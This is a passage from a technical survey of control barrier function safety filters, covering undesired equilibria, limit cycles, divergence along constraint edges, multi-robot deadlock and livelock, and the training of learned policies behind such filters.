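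- Among five elliptical obstacles inside a box, they found three stable undesired equilibria, one of them near a corner of the box. After training, all the undesired equilibria that remained were unstable, and every sampled run reached the goal.

These results show that retuning can remove several traps at once. However, the evidence that the traps are gone comes from sampled paths. The optimization also guarantees at most an approximate local optimum of the score, which may still leave traps. Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear systems and controllers to future work.

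For some obstacles, no linear controller that stabilizes the goal can remove the stopping point. Mestres and colleagues give an example with two state variables and one action, in which the obstacle is a cup that opens away from the goal. The system can stay still only where the action cancels its drift, and with a single action this is possible only along one line through the goal, whichever controller is used. The line meets the inside of the cup at about (3.16, 7.62), and that point is an asymptotically stable rest point for every linear controller that stabilizes the goal. Their argument doesn't establish whether a nonlinear controller could avoid it.

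### Rewriting the optimization

The 2020 remedy by Reis and colleagues modifies the program with a soft Lyapunov constraint. Since a velocity-controlled system can rest on the edge only where the gradients of V and h are parallel, the new program keeps them from lining up there by rotating V around the goal during the run. It measures how far they are from parallel by

D = ½‖∇V‖²‖∇h‖² sin²ψ

where ψ is the angle between them, and an added constraint keeps D above a small positive number near the edge. The rotation works only if V is not perfectly round, since turning a round function changes nothing.

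Reis and colleagues prove that the modified program has no rest points on the edge. In their simulations, runs that had got stuck behind the disc now reached the goal, for the simple velocity-controlled system and two nonlinear ones. The theorem does not establish that every run reaches the goal, and Tan and Dimarogonas point out that Reis and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the modified program always has a solution.

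Tan and Dimarogonas avoid that assumption but remove fewer rest points. They start from a nominal controller that always lowers V, add it to the model, and let the program choose only the correction. Suppose the system came to rest inside the safe set, away from the goal. Only the Lyapunov constraint would be active there, so the correction would be −μgᵀ∇V for some μ ≥ 0. The nominal velocity F would then have to satisfy

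F = μggᵀ∇V

Multiplying both sides by ∇Vᵀ gives ∇V·F on the left, which is negative because the controller lowers V. The right side is μ‖gᵀ∇V‖², which can't be negative, so no such rest point exists.

The change eliminates the circle of rest points that the soft constraint produced around the goal in the earlier example. With u = −2x as the nominal controller, the simulated robot reached the goal itself, whatever the penalty on the Lyapunov constraint. It could still stop at (0, 6), behind the obstacle. The change also removes rest points on the edge at which b = 0, but for a disc and a velocity-controlled point, b is never zero on the edge, so the rest points caused by the filter remain.

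### Several obstacles and notches

When obstacles overlap, the system can also stop where their edges meet. The 2025 analysis by Reis and colleagues covers filters with several barrier conditions. The system can rest at a corner only if nonnegative pushes along the gradients of the active barriers add up to cancel the nominal velocity. This can happen for a range of nominal velocity directions at a corner, but for only one direction at a point on a smooth edge.

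Two discs of radius 1, centred at (2, 0.8) and (2, −0.8), have edges that meet in a notch at (2.6, 0), on the far side from a goal at the origin. At the notch, the filter can push along (0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). Even a controller with equal rates, which has no trap at a single disc, proposes (−2.6, 0) there, and equal pushes along the two directions cancel it. The filter also cancels any other proposal within 53° of the direction to the goal. While both conditions are active, both barrier functions shrink at the rate α, so the point converges to the notch from every nearby safe state. To avoid this trap, the controller would have to propose a large detour before the point settles in the notch.

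A designer can merge several barriers into a single smooth one, as Chen and colleagues did for their five obstacles:

h̃ = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−βhⱼ)

With M barriers, h̃ is never above the smallest hⱼ and at most (ln M)/β below it, so the merged safe set is slightly smaller than the original. The formula makes the filter easier to compute. It rounds off corners but doesn't fill in notches, and a rounded notch can trap the point in the same way as the waist of the peanut-shaped obstacle.

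The ball-world method that Reis and colleagues summarize uses a nonlinear transformation to turn every nonconvex obstacle into a ball in new coordinates, and the balls move out of the system's path. This removes stable undesired equilibria even with several nonconvex obstacles. The designer needs to know the obstacles' shapes well enough to construct the transformation, which is much more demanding than measuring the distance to the nearest surface.

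### Remembering which side was chosen

The topological obstruction applies to controllers whose action depends smoothly on the current state alone. A controller that also stores a discrete choice, such as "pass above" or "pass below", can act differently at the same position on different runs, so the obstruction doesn't apply to it.

The disc example shows how this could work. When the filter first becomes active, let the controller choose a side and store it. Until the filter lets go, the system adds a constant velocity around the disc toward that side. This motion is perpendicular to ∇h, so it doesn't change ḣ and the barrier condition still holds. With equal rates of 1 and an added speed of 1, a point on the edge moves according to

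φ̇ = 2 sin φ + 1

The point reaches 120° in about 0.94 time units even when it starts exactly at the old saddle. With rates of 1 and 6, the controller pulls the point back toward (3, 0) along the edge at a speed of at most 1.2, so an added speed of 1.5 is enough to escape the trap there too.

The stored choice matters because of measurement errors. A controller that chose a side from the measured offset at every update would change direction whenever an error changed the offset's sign. Close to the axis, it could switch back and forth and stay in place. With a stored choice, an error can affect only the initial choice of side.

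The chosen side may be a dead end, for example if a wall joins the obstacle there. The controller then needs a rule for switching sides, but if it switches too readily, the back-and-forth motion returns. The rotating Lyapunov function also stores information between moments, its current angle, but that angle varies continuously. Tan and Dimarogonas list hybrid control, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches such as a change of side, among the open problems for achieving both safety and convergence from almost every starting point.

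## Oscillation and divergence inside the safe set

A filtered system can also keep moving without ever reaching its goal. Its state may circle forever, or grow without limit, while the barrier condition holds at every moment. Unlike chattering, this circling is smooth and doesn't depend on how often the filter updates. An isolated closed path that the system repeats forever is called a limit cycle.

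### Sliding along the edge

A linear system with its goal at the origin and one linear constraint has h(x) = cᵀx + d with d > 0. While the filter is active, ḣ = −αh, so h decays toward zero at the rate α. This determines only the motion toward the edge. Motion along the edge depends on the zero dynamics, which describe how the rest of the state evolves while h stays fixed. If they are unstable, the state can diverge along the edge without ever violating the constraint.

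Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, study the smallest systems in which this happens, with two state variables and one action. A change of coordinates brings them all into the form

q̇ = v, v̇ = −q − 2ζv + u, h = kq + v + d

Here q is a position and v is a velocity. The nominal controller is already part of these equations, so the nominal input is u = 0. Without a filter, the system behaves like a mass on a spring with friction and comes to rest at the goal, q = 0.

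Three numbers determine the filtered system's behaviour, and d only sets the scale. The damping ratio ζ measures friction, and a system with ζ below 1 overshoots and oscillates before it settles. The gain α is measured relative to the system's natural frequency. The third number, k, is the normalized zero, which sets the motion along the edge. On the edge h = 0, so v = −kq − d and therefore

q̇ = −kq − d

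If k is positive, this motion settles down. If k is negative, q moves away from the point −d/k at a rate of |k|.

Take k = −0.5 and d = 1. The constraint becomes v ≥ 0.5q − 1, a minimum velocity that rises with position. This minimum is positive beyond q = 2, so the system must keep moving away from the goal, faster and faster. If it starts on the edge at q = 3, it reaches q ≈ 150 after 10 time units, and h stays at zero throughout. The nominal controller alone would bring it back to the goal, but only by breaking the constraint.

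The filter isn't to blame for these runs, since no safe controller could do better. Mestres and colleagues proved a general version in 2025. Every linear system with fewer independent actions than state variables has some safe set for which any controller gives unbounded trajectories. To construct one, they pick a combination w of the state variables whose rate of change doesn't depend directly on the action, such as the position q above. They then choose the constraint so that, for some positive numbers r and s,

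ẇ = rw + s(h − d)

As long as h ≥ 0, w grows at a rate of at least rw − sd, so once w exceeds sd/r it grows forever. In the example, r = 0.5 and s = 1, so the limit is q = 2. This result applies only to starts beyond the limit, and it holds for every controller that keeps the system in the safe set but not for one that leaves it. If the system has as many independent actions as state variables, no such w exists.

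### How the gain changes the region of attraction

For planar systems, the sign of k determines whether the system reaches the goal from every starting state. Kiss and colleagues prove that if k is positive, the system converges exponentially from every starting state, whatever the gain. If k is zero, it still always converges, but from far away it may first travel a long distance at constant speed.

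The reason is visible in the acceleration that the filter allows:

v̇ = max{−q − 2ζv, −kαq − (k + α)v − αd}

The first expression is the nominal acceleration, and the second is the least acceleration that meets the barrier condition. If k is positive, the resulting force always pulls the system toward the goal, and friction always removes energy. The friction coefficient is 2ζ while the filter is inactive and k + α while it is active.

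If k is negative and the gain α is below |k|, k + α is also negative, and the filter adds energy to the motion while it is active. Small swings never activate the filter, so they die out. Larger swings may gain more energy while the filter is active than they lose while it is inactive. A new rest point, a saddle, also appears on the edge at q = −d/k.

Kiss and colleagues compare three gains for ζ = 0.1, k = −0.5 and d = 1, which puts the saddle at q = 2. The last column of the table comes from solving the equations above for systems that start at rest. All such starts up to q = 2 are safe.

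| Gain | Friction while the filter is active | Boundary of the region of attraction | Starts at rest that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.30 | an unstable periodic orbit around the goal | −0.44 < q < 0.81 |
| 0.2955 | −0.20 | a loop that leaves the saddle and returns to it | −0.70 < q < 2 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | the curve of states that lead into the saddle | −1.03 < q < 2 |

At the lowest gain, a system that starts at rest at q = −0.5 never settles at the goal, although h is 1.25 at the start. The nominal controller accelerates it to the right, and it passes the goal at a speed of about 0.42. The controller then brakes, which lowers h, so the filter limits the braking. The system coasts past q = 2, and from there the constraint forces it to keep going. A controller that braked harder at the start could have stopped it in time without breaking the constraint. This run fails because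 of the filter's low gain, unlike those that start beyond q = 2.

The periodic orbit at this gain is unstable, so no run settles on it. Runs that start inside it spiral in to the goal, and runs that start just outside it swing wider until they escape. As the gain rises, the orbit grows until it touches the saddle at a gain of 0.2955, and above that gain no periodic orbit exists. The loop at 0.2955 takes infinitely long to complete because the motion slows without limit near the saddle.

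A higher gain enlarges the set of starts that succeed. But even with an arbitrarily high gain, a system that starts at rest to the left of q ≈ −2.74 escapes, because the nominal controller overshoots to q = 2 by itself.

Kiss and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such transition gain for every negative k and every ζ below 1, and that it is below |k|. More friction lowers this gain, and when ζ is 1 or more, no gain produces a periodic orbit. For ζ below 1, the safe part of the region of attraction is bounded, so runs that start far enough away never converge to the desired equilibrium. For ζ of 1 or more, it is unbounded if the gain is at least as large as the slowest decay rate of the nominal system. In all these cases, a run that starts safe but outside the region of attraction converges to the saddle, stays on the boundary orbit or loop, or diverges while h tends to zero.

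### A car that stays within its sideslip limit

Negative values of k occur in ordinary machines. Kiss and colleagues model a car whose filter limits its sideslip, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, to 2 degrees on one side. The filter can only add steering. The car is stable without the filter at every speed, and k changes sign at 12.9 metres per second.

At 10 metres per second, every run returns to straight driving. At 30 metres per second, k is −5.13, and a car with zero sideslip recovers only if its turn rate is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside this range, the filter steers harder and harder to hold the sideslip limit while the car turns ever faster. A real car's tyres would lose grip long before that, but the linear model doesn't include loss of grip. The gain in this example is 2 per second, far above the transition gain of 0.155, so the failures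 come from the saddle, not a periodic orbit.

The sideslip limit, the steering and the speed determine k, so retuning the controller or the filter doesn't change its sign. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) shows that this holds for every linear system with a single action and one straight constraint. An engineer who wants recovery from every starting state then has to change the constraint, add an actuator or, in this case, reduce the speed.

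### More than two state variables

With more state variables, the zero dynamics have several rates of growth or decay, known as the zeros of the constraint. Mestres and colleagues (2026) prove that a single positive real zero is enough for some trajectories to grow without bound along the edge of the safe set. A search for undesired equilibria can miss this danger, because the filter adds one only if the number of positive real zeros is odd. A system with two positive real zeros therefore has unbounded trajectories but no undesired equilibrium.

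Zeros can also come in complex pairs, and the motion along the edge then spirals. Mestres and colleagues give two simulated examples with three state variables in which this spiral grows. In one, the system still reaches the goal from every starting point, presumably because the spiral carries the state to a region where the filter switches off and the nominal controller takes over. In the other, the system can diverge.

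In a plane, two paths can't cross, so a bounded path has to approach a rest point, a closed path, or a loop through rest points. In three dimensions, paths can pass over and under each other, which allows other kinds of motion.

Mestres and colleagues construct a limit cycle by adding a third dimension to the disc example. The obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), and the goal is the origin. The nominal controller shrinks the first coordinate at a rate of 1 and the other two at a rate of 6. It also rotates the point around the first axis at 1 radian per time unit.

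In the plane, these rates gave two saddles on the disc's edge at x₁ = 2.4. On the ball, the saddles become a ring of radius 0.92. Everywhere on it, the nominal controller pushes the point into the ball at a speed of 6, and the filter exactly cancels this inward motion. Only the rotation remains, so the point circles the ring forever, once every 6.28 time units. Because the ring lies on the edge of the safe set, changing the gain or using a different barrier function for the same ball doesn't remove the cycle.

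Few runs would end this way, however, because a small offset along the ball's surface grows at a rate of 4.2, as it does at the disc's saddles. A disturbed point therefore leaves the ring and moves either to the goal or to the stable rest point at (3, 0, 0).

A limit cycle can also attract trajectories. In a three-variable example by Kiss and colleagues, the nominal system is stable, the zeros are −1 and −2, and the goal is the only rest point. These conditions would guarantee convergence in a two-variable system, but here every computed run that started outside a narrow region around the goal ended in the same oscillation. The nominal and filtered motions are each stable on their own, but the system keeps switching between them and never settles. In another example, with an unstable nominal controller, the filtered system kept moving chaotically and never crossed the edge.

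Marchese and colleagues published a more physical case in 2025, a system of two masses joined by a flexible link. Kiss and colleagues describe its filtered motion as an oscillation, while Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026) say in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* that it diverges. Both groups agree that both modes are stable and that the complete system isn't.

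### Conditions that rule these failures out

If the edge of the safe set is bounded, as it is around an obstacle of finite size, a high enough gain prevents divergence. Mestres and colleagues prove this for any number of dimensions and any bounded set of starting states. The nominal controller has a Lyapunov function V, which falls along every unfiltered path. Some surface of constant V encloses the obstacle and all the starting states. On this surface h is positive, so a high enough gain keeps the filter inactive there. V therefore falls at the surface, and no run can cross it outward. The required gain depends on how far out the starting states lie. The argument doesn't work for a straight wall that extends to infinity, like the constraints above.

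In the plane, a high enough gain also rules out limit cycles inside the safe set, provided the unsafe region has finitely many separate pieces. Suppose a cycle surrounded the goal but no obstacle. Some path of the nominal system leads from the edge of the safe set to the goal without touching the edge again. With a high enough gain, the filter leaves this path unchanged, so it is also a path of the filtered system. In the plane, it would have to cross the cycle, which is impossible. Similar arguments cover cycles that surround obstacles. Every bounded run that starts safe then converges to a rest point, though not necessarily to the goal. The ball example shows that this fails in three dimensions.

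For straight constraints, the main requirement is that the zero dynamics be stable, which control engineers call the minimum-phase condition. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) adapts this condition to barrier filters. A filter keeps h from becoming negative but doesn't hold it at zero, so h can act on the other variables as a nonnegative input. In some nonlinear systems, such an input can stabilize variables that would diverge if h were held at zero. In linear systems with one action it can't, and the adapted condition reduces to the ordinary minimum-phase condition.

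Choi and colleagues prove that, when the condition holds, some controller can satisfy the barrier condition and keep the whole state bounded. In the nonlinear case, the proof also requires sufficiently stable internal dynamics and a high enough gain. The result doesn't guarantee that a filter behind an arbitrary nominal controller will keep the state bounded. Stable zeros don't guarantee convergence either when there are three state variables, as the attracting limit cycle shows.

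A stronger test does guarantee convergence for linear systems of any dimension with one straight constraint. Let A₀ be the matrix that governs the motion while the filter is inactive and Ã the matrix that governs it while the filter is active. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues proved that the system converges exponentially from every starting point if both matrices are stable and the product A₀Ã has no negative real eigenvalue. Then a single quadratic Lyapunov function decreases in both modes, so switching between them can't cause divergence. Mestres and colleagues also turn the test into a convex optimization problem that finds a suitable nominal controller if one exists. Some systems that fail the test still converge, and Kiss and colleagues show that the test isn't needed in two dimensions.

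Lawan and colleagues treat the case in which the action first appears in the nth derivative of h, where n is the number of state variables, as it does for the two masses. The system then has no zero dynamics and the filtered mode is always stable, so any failure must come from switching. They show that a common quadratic Lyapunov function exists exactly when the ratio of two polynomials, one from the nominal system and one from the filter's gains, has a positive real part at every frequency. They also derive a nominal controller that never activates the filter, because it already moves h as an active filter would. However, this controller requires very large actions when the filter settings are fast. Raising all n filter gains by a factor of 10 raises the controller's gain by roughly a factor of 10ⁿ.

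With several straight constraints, the system has a different mode for each combination of active constraints. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) shows that the gain affects only how fast the state approaches the active edges, and that any unstable motion runs parallel to them. An unstable mode doesn't always lead to divergence, since the state may slide into another constraint that changes the mode. The state diverges if the safe set extends to infinity in the unstable direction and no other constraint becomes active on the way. The paper gives a test for this case and others that guarantee boundedness or convergence.

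### Stability margins while the filter is active

A system that converges in simulation may still tolerate little error. Two measures of this tolerance are the gain margin, which is how much the strength of the feedback can change before the system becomes unstable, and the phase margin, which is how much extra lag the system can take before it does. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) calculates both for a system with a position and a velocity, whose filter limits the velocity. The nominal system has a gain margin of 8.14 decibels, or a factor of about 2.6, and a phase margin of 47.2 degrees. While the filter is active, both margins are zero.

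All the plotted runs nevertheless reach the goal. While the filter holds the velocity at its limit, the system is in the borderline case k = 0, where the position changes at a constant speed and the motion is neither stable nor unstable. This motion carries the system toward the goal until the filter switches off. The zero margins are therefore real, but they apply only to this temporary phase and don't mean that the whole run is about to become unstable.

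Autenrieb and colleagues propose filtering the reference signal, which sets the controller's target state, instead of filtering the action. This leaves the control law unchanged, which matters for aircraft whose controllers have already passed certification. However, when the filter is active, the reference depends on the state, which adds a second feedback path. They prove that small deviations from an operating point still decay at or above a chosen rate if the filtered reference is not too sensitive to the state.

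Filtering the reference instead of the action does not change the motion of a system with one action, one reference signal and a controller without memory. When the filter is active, the barrier condition becomes an equation with only one solution for the action, so both filters execute the same action and have the same margins if they use the same barrier function and gain. Filtering the reference can still help a controller with memory. An ordinary filter blocks the action without changing the target, so a controller that adds up its past errors keeps accumulating them while the filter is active.

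## Deadlock among several robots

Robots that share a space can bring one another to a standstill even without fixed obstacles. Each robot's collision filter works correctly, but it has to avoid another robot whose filter is reacting to the first robot.

### Two robots head-on

Suppose two robots have to change places. Robot 1 starts at (−2, 0) and has its goal at (3, 0), just behind robot 2. Robot 2 starts at (2, 0) and has its goal at (−3, 0), just behind robot 1. The action is the velocity, and each nominal controller proposes a velocity equal to the displacement to its goal. The robots' centres, p₁ and p₂, must stay at least D = 1 apart, so

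h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖² − D²

The barrier condition restricts both velocities at once:

2(p₁ − p₂)·(u₁ − u₂) ≥ −αh

A central computer could choose the two velocities together. If each robot runs its own filter, the robots have to divide the condition between them. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, give each robot half of it:

(p₁ − p₂)·u₁ ≥ −αh/4 and (p₂ − p₁)·u₂ ≥ −αh/4

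While the robots face each other at a distance d, each robot's half of the constraint limits its speed toward the other to α(d² − 1)/(4d). This limit falls to zero as d approaches 1, so the robots slow down and come to rest at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). There, Robot 1 still proposes a velocity of (3.5, 0), and its filter cancels it by adding (−3.5, 0). Robot 2 proposes (−3.5, 0), and its filter adds (3.5, 0).

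Grover and his co-authors interpret this as a balance of forces. A robot i with gain kᵢ and goal gᵢ is in deadlock when

−kᵢ(pᵢ − gᵢ) + ½ Σ μᵢⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ) = 0

The first term is the pull toward the goal. The sum covers the robots j that are exactly D away, and each pushes robot i back like a spring with stiffness μᵢⱼ, the Lagrange multiplier. In the example, the pull is 3.5 and the multiplier is 7. The equation is the single-robot condition for a rest point, with other robots in place of the obstacle. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) had already derived the same balance for robots that control their acceleration, in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*.

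### Whether a small push frees them

Now tilt the line between the two robots by a small angle φ. Each correction points along this line, so the filters don't affect how fast it turns. The pulls toward the goals do turn it, and with the goals G = 6 apart the rate is

φ̇ = (G/D) sin φ = 6 sin φ

A tilt of 0.001 radians grows to about 100° in 1.3 time units. The filters then become inactive, and both robots reach their goals. Unequal gains don't change this conclusion. With unequal gains, the product of the two sideways motions' growth rates is −k₁k₂G/D, which is always negative, so one of the motions always grows.

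A push ends the standstill only if it is sideways and the robots have room to move around each other. In a corridor only slightly wider than one robot, the walls keep the tilt small. The result also assumes that the controllers steer straight for the goal. If both robots corrected sideways offsets more than 1 + G/D = 7 times as fast as forward ones, the standstill would be stable, just as a large difference in rates creates a trap behind a disc.

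Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) report in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* that *Multiagent Systems With CBF-Based Controllers* (2023) identifies the two-robot deadlock as an unstable saddle. The 2023 paper treats this instability as a benefit because it helps robots reach their destinations without gridlock.

### What the deadlock theorems establish

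Grover and colleagues prove that two kinds of starting position lead to deadlock. In one, two robots and their goals lie on a single line, and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. The robots then deadlock whatever their gains, so making one more aggressive doesn't help. At first neither filter is active, then one is, and finally both are, while the distance between them shrinks to D. Neither robot ever moves sideways to let the other pass.

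In the other case, three robots with equal gains start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each has its goal straight across the centre, at the same distance. They too stop D apart. These conditions are sufficient for deadlock but may not cover every start that leads to it.

Other theorems describe the deadlock set, the set of all states in which every robot is deadlocked. As with a single robot, the filter must be active at a standstill, so each deadlocked robot has a neighbour exactly D away and the deadlock set lies on the boundary of the safe set. For two robots, the deadlock set is never empty, because the forces balance whenever robot 1 stands between the two goals and robot 2 stands at distance D from it, on the side of robot 1's goal. In the example, the pair could rest anywhere from (−3, 0) and (−2, 0) to (3, 0) and (4, 0), excluding those two end positions. Grover and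 colleagues also prove that the two-robot set is bounded and has measure zero, meaning it takes up no volume in the space of all states.

None of these theorems establishes whether a deadlock is stable, so the measure-zero result doesn't support the 2019 paper's conclusion that random pushes are a feasible way out. The trap behind the disc is a single point, but it attracts the system from a large region. Two robots escape because their standstill is unstable, not because the deadlock set is small. Grover and colleagues themselves warn that pushed robots may fall back into deadlock when the same filter resumes control, and that a push can violate safety.

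### Why three robots are harder to free

When three robots stand in a triangle, by contrast, each has two neighbours at distance D, so its filter has two active conditions, which together fix both components of its velocity. The controller's proposal has no effect as long as it points between the two neighbours. In the symmetric case it points at the centre of the triangle, 30° from the direction of either neighbour. After a small push, all three values of h shrink at the rate α again, and the robots settle into a triangle close to the old one. The standstill therefore persists after small pushes in any direction, as it does in a notch between two fixed discs.

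Grover and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their equations and fits what they observed. Three robots can also deadlock in a chain, in which the two outer robots each touch only the middle one, but an outer robot can usually slip around its single neighbour, as in the two-robot case. In simulations and experiments, Grover and colleagues saw only triangular deadlocks.

Dividing the barrier condition contributes to the problem. If all three robots circled their common centre, the distances between them would stay the same and none would collide. But each robot would have to move toward the current position of one neighbour, which its half of the condition forbids. A filter that chose all the velocities jointly would allow the robots to circle. This may help explain a result in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (Jankovic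 and Santillo, 2020). In the paper's randomized simulations, robots that calculated only their own action made less progress than robots that included every robot's actions in the calculation. One of the better policies needed no communication, because each robot estimated the others' actions and corrected its estimates by observing their behaviour.

The number of possible deadlocks grows quickly with the number of robots. Grover and colleagues distinguish arrangements by which pairs of robots are exactly D apart, and find 1 arrangement for two robots, 4 for three and 18 for four. Rings and chains alone give ½(N + 1)(N − 1)! arrangements for N ≥ 3, which is about two million for ten robots. Grover and colleagues therefore developed their resolution procedure only for two and three robots.

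### Detecting a deadlock and turning around it

The procedure has three phases. In the first, the robots run their ordinary filters and use small thresholds to detect a standstill away from their goals. In the second, a different controller rotates them around their fixed common centre at a constant distance D, until the line between them points the same way as the line between their goals. In the third, the nominal controllers take over without the filter. In the two-robot example, the distance between the robots grows steadily from 1 to 6 during this last phase, so no filter is needed.

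Grover and colleagues prove that this procedure brings two robots to their goals without another deadlock if the goals are more than D apart. For robots that control their acceleration, the proof also requires overdamped controllers, so that the robots don't overshoot. The extension to three robots, which they describe as trivial, handles only the triangle. They call the procedure decentralized because each robot computes its own action, but each robot has to know the direction between the goals, and all of them have to change phase together.

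Grover and colleagues tested the procedure on small, wheeled Khepera IV robots. Two robots deadlocked only if they faced each other exactly at the start. Sensor noise made this hard to arrange, so the team placed them in a deadlock position instead. Three robots deadlocked without such help, and someone had to intervene by hand when they used the ordinary filter. With the procedure, all three reached their goals. The tests show that the manoeuvre works on real machines, but the team reports no success rates.

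Waiting for a standstill also makes avoidance slower. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates two robots approaching each other from 6 metres apart. With the procedure by Grover and colleagues, the robots stood still for about 2 seconds and took 3.9 seconds in total to avoid each other. With the paper's own rule, which starts a turn as soon as the collision constraint becomes active, they took 2.2 seconds.

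### Deciding who goes first

A fixed priority removes the need to detect deadlock. Suppose robot 2 in the head-on example is solely responsible for satisfying the barrier condition and robot 1 ignores it. If the two are exactly in line, robot 1 drives to its goal at (3, 0) and pushes robot 2 back to (4, 0), where robot 2 stays stuck behind it until some disturbance moves it sideways. Priority determines which robot moves first, but one robot still has to leave the line for both to reach their goals.

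Priority is better suited to crossings and doorways, where the robots only need to use the same spot at different times. *LiveNet* (2024) extends the current paths of two robots and calculates when each would reach the crossing point. The robot that would arrive first goes first, and the other slows down. The calculation assumes that the other robot keeps its speed and heading. An exact tie needs another rule. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) breaks ties by requiring one robot to be faster than the other by a set factor, while keeping the total change in speed as small as possible. With a factor of 2, two robots both moving at speed 1 change to 1.2 and 0.6. The robots still have to agree on which of them speeds up.

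### Acting only when the risk is high

*Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the rotating Lyapunov function of Reis and colleagues to groups of robots. The original method can make robots take detours long before they meet. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each robot a risk score, which is a constant plus the average of −ḣ − αh over all other robots. A smooth switch turns this score into a weight between 0 and 1, so that the robot pursues its ordinary goal when risk is low and the rotation takes over when risk is high.

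Each robot needs to know the positions and velocities of all the others. The theorem guarantees no deadlock if the pull toward the goal and the direction to the other robot are not lined up at the start. This guarantee does not cover the exact head-on case, in which the optimization may have no solution. As a practical fallback, the robot stops while the function rotates at a small constant rate.

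In a simulation, four robots exchanging places stalled under the ordinary program, but all reached their goals under both the original remedy and the adaptive one. The adaptive remedy was faster. In tests with up to 12 robots, it also left them closer to their goals on average after 500 steps. Four real robots exchanged places around a fifth, stationary one.

### A shared barrier with yielding preferences

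Rostomyan and colleagues consider robots on fixed, straight corridors that cross in a shared zone. Each robot can speed up or brake but can't leave its corridor. A central controller collects all the robots' states and solves one quadratic program for all the accelerations. The program's barrier function allows at most one robot inside the zone at a time, and the zone's radius depends on the robots' stopping distances.

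The controller influences the order of crossing, without fixing it, through a yielding matrix in its objective. For two robots, the entries q₁₂ and q₂₁ express which one should preferably give way. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, the program favours more acceleration for robot 1, even before the barrier condition becomes active. In simulations with two robots in identical starting positions, reversing the entries reversed the order of crossing. When the preferred robot broke down 10 metres before the centre, the other one went first.

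Rostomyan and colleagues prove that no deadlock state exists under two conditions. Every nominal controller must output a positive acceleration when all the robots are at rest, and one preferred robot must have, against every other robot, a positive entry that is larger than the reverse entry. A stationary robot's acceleration has no immediate effect on h, so at a standstill the barrier condition can't restrict the preferred robot, and the program always gives some robot a positive acceleration. This rules out a standstill in which no robot has cleared the zone, but it doesn't prove that every robot eventually crosses.

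The program always has a solution because it may relax the barrier condition by an amount called slack, at a cost set by a penalty p. Raising p doesn't remove all of the slack. Let ḣ_b be the rate of change of h when every robot brakes as hard as it can. The slack must then be at least

max{0, −ḣ_b − αh}

which depends on neither p nor the yielding matrix. For example, if all the robots have stopped slightly too close to the centre, with h = −0.5, then ḣ is zero whatever the program chooses. With the gain of 1.3 from the simulations, the slack has to be at least 0.65.

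If s is the largest value of this minimum over the states considered, the actual slack is at most √(s² + 2B/p), where B is a constant that depends on the rest of the objective. Raising the penalty p shrinks only the second term. Rostomyan and colleagues compensate for the remaining slack with a larger safety margin, so the robots' limited braking forces them to keep more distance.

### From standstill to endless avoidance

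A rule that prevents standstills may still leave the robots moving forever without reaching their goals, which engineers call livelock. Two people in a hallway do this briefly when they keep stepping to the same side. In the head-on example, the robots separate if each steps to its own right. If one steps right and the other left, they move the same way and stay face to face. If both then change sides, they still block each other.

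A shared convention prevents this mistake. *Deconfliction of Motion Paths with Traffic Inspired Rules* combines barrier filters with traffic rules, including a right-hand rule for robots that are close to deadlock. But always passing on the same side can fail. Li and colleagues simulated ten robots among one fixed and two moving obstacles. Under a left-hand rule, two robots kept trying to pass on the left of an obstacle that was moving to their left, and they never reached their goals.

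This is only limited evidence of endless avoidance, because the simulation covered a limited time and the avoidance was not mutual: the obstacle followed its own course without reacting to the robots. The same two robots also missed their goals in this scenario under Li and colleagues' own rule, which picks the side that needs the smaller turn. Li and colleagues attribute this to limits on the robots' control inputs, which kept the robots from returning quickly enough.

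Grover and colleagues report no oscillation in their simulations and therefore don't analyze livelock. Their convergence theorem does rule it out for two robots that follow the three-phase procedure. The guarantees by Zhang and colleagues and by Rostomyan and colleagues rule out only standstills, so for larger groups the evidence that robots reach their goals comes from individual simulations and demonstrations.

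## What learned policies do when trained with or without the filter

Most of the controllers described so far were fixed formulas, designed without the filter in mind. A learned policy can instead train on the filtered system, where stalling or oscillating may cost it reward. This possibility supports a strong claim, that engineers can design safety and task performance separately by building the filter once and then training any policy behind it. The argument has four premises:

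- The filter keeps the system safe whatever the policy proposes.
- The filter never blocks a safe action.
- The policy learns to do the task as well as anything can on the filtered system.
- The same filter runs after training.

If all four premises hold, the filtered policy performs as well as the best policy that stays safe, as in the ideal case Hsu and colleagues describe. Engineers often train a policy without a filter and add one afterwards, which usually breaks the third premise.

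### A drone trained both ways

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of using the filter during training. They trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie drone around a figure-eight in five seconds, with 50 actions per second. The reward at each step was at most 1 and fell with distance from the reference path, so the highest possible return was 250. The position limits were 5 percent smaller than the figure-eight, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without leaving them.

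Some policies were trained without a filter and received a fixed penalty (sometimes zero) for each step outside the limits. Others were trained with a predictive filter and received a penalty for each correction, a chosen weight times the correction's squared size. Their training runs started only from states that the filter could keep safe. Each version was trained with five random seeds and tested in flights from 100 starting states, with and without the filter. The returns in the table exclude all penalties. The input-rate norm, the measure of chattering introduced earlier, comes from the filtered flights.

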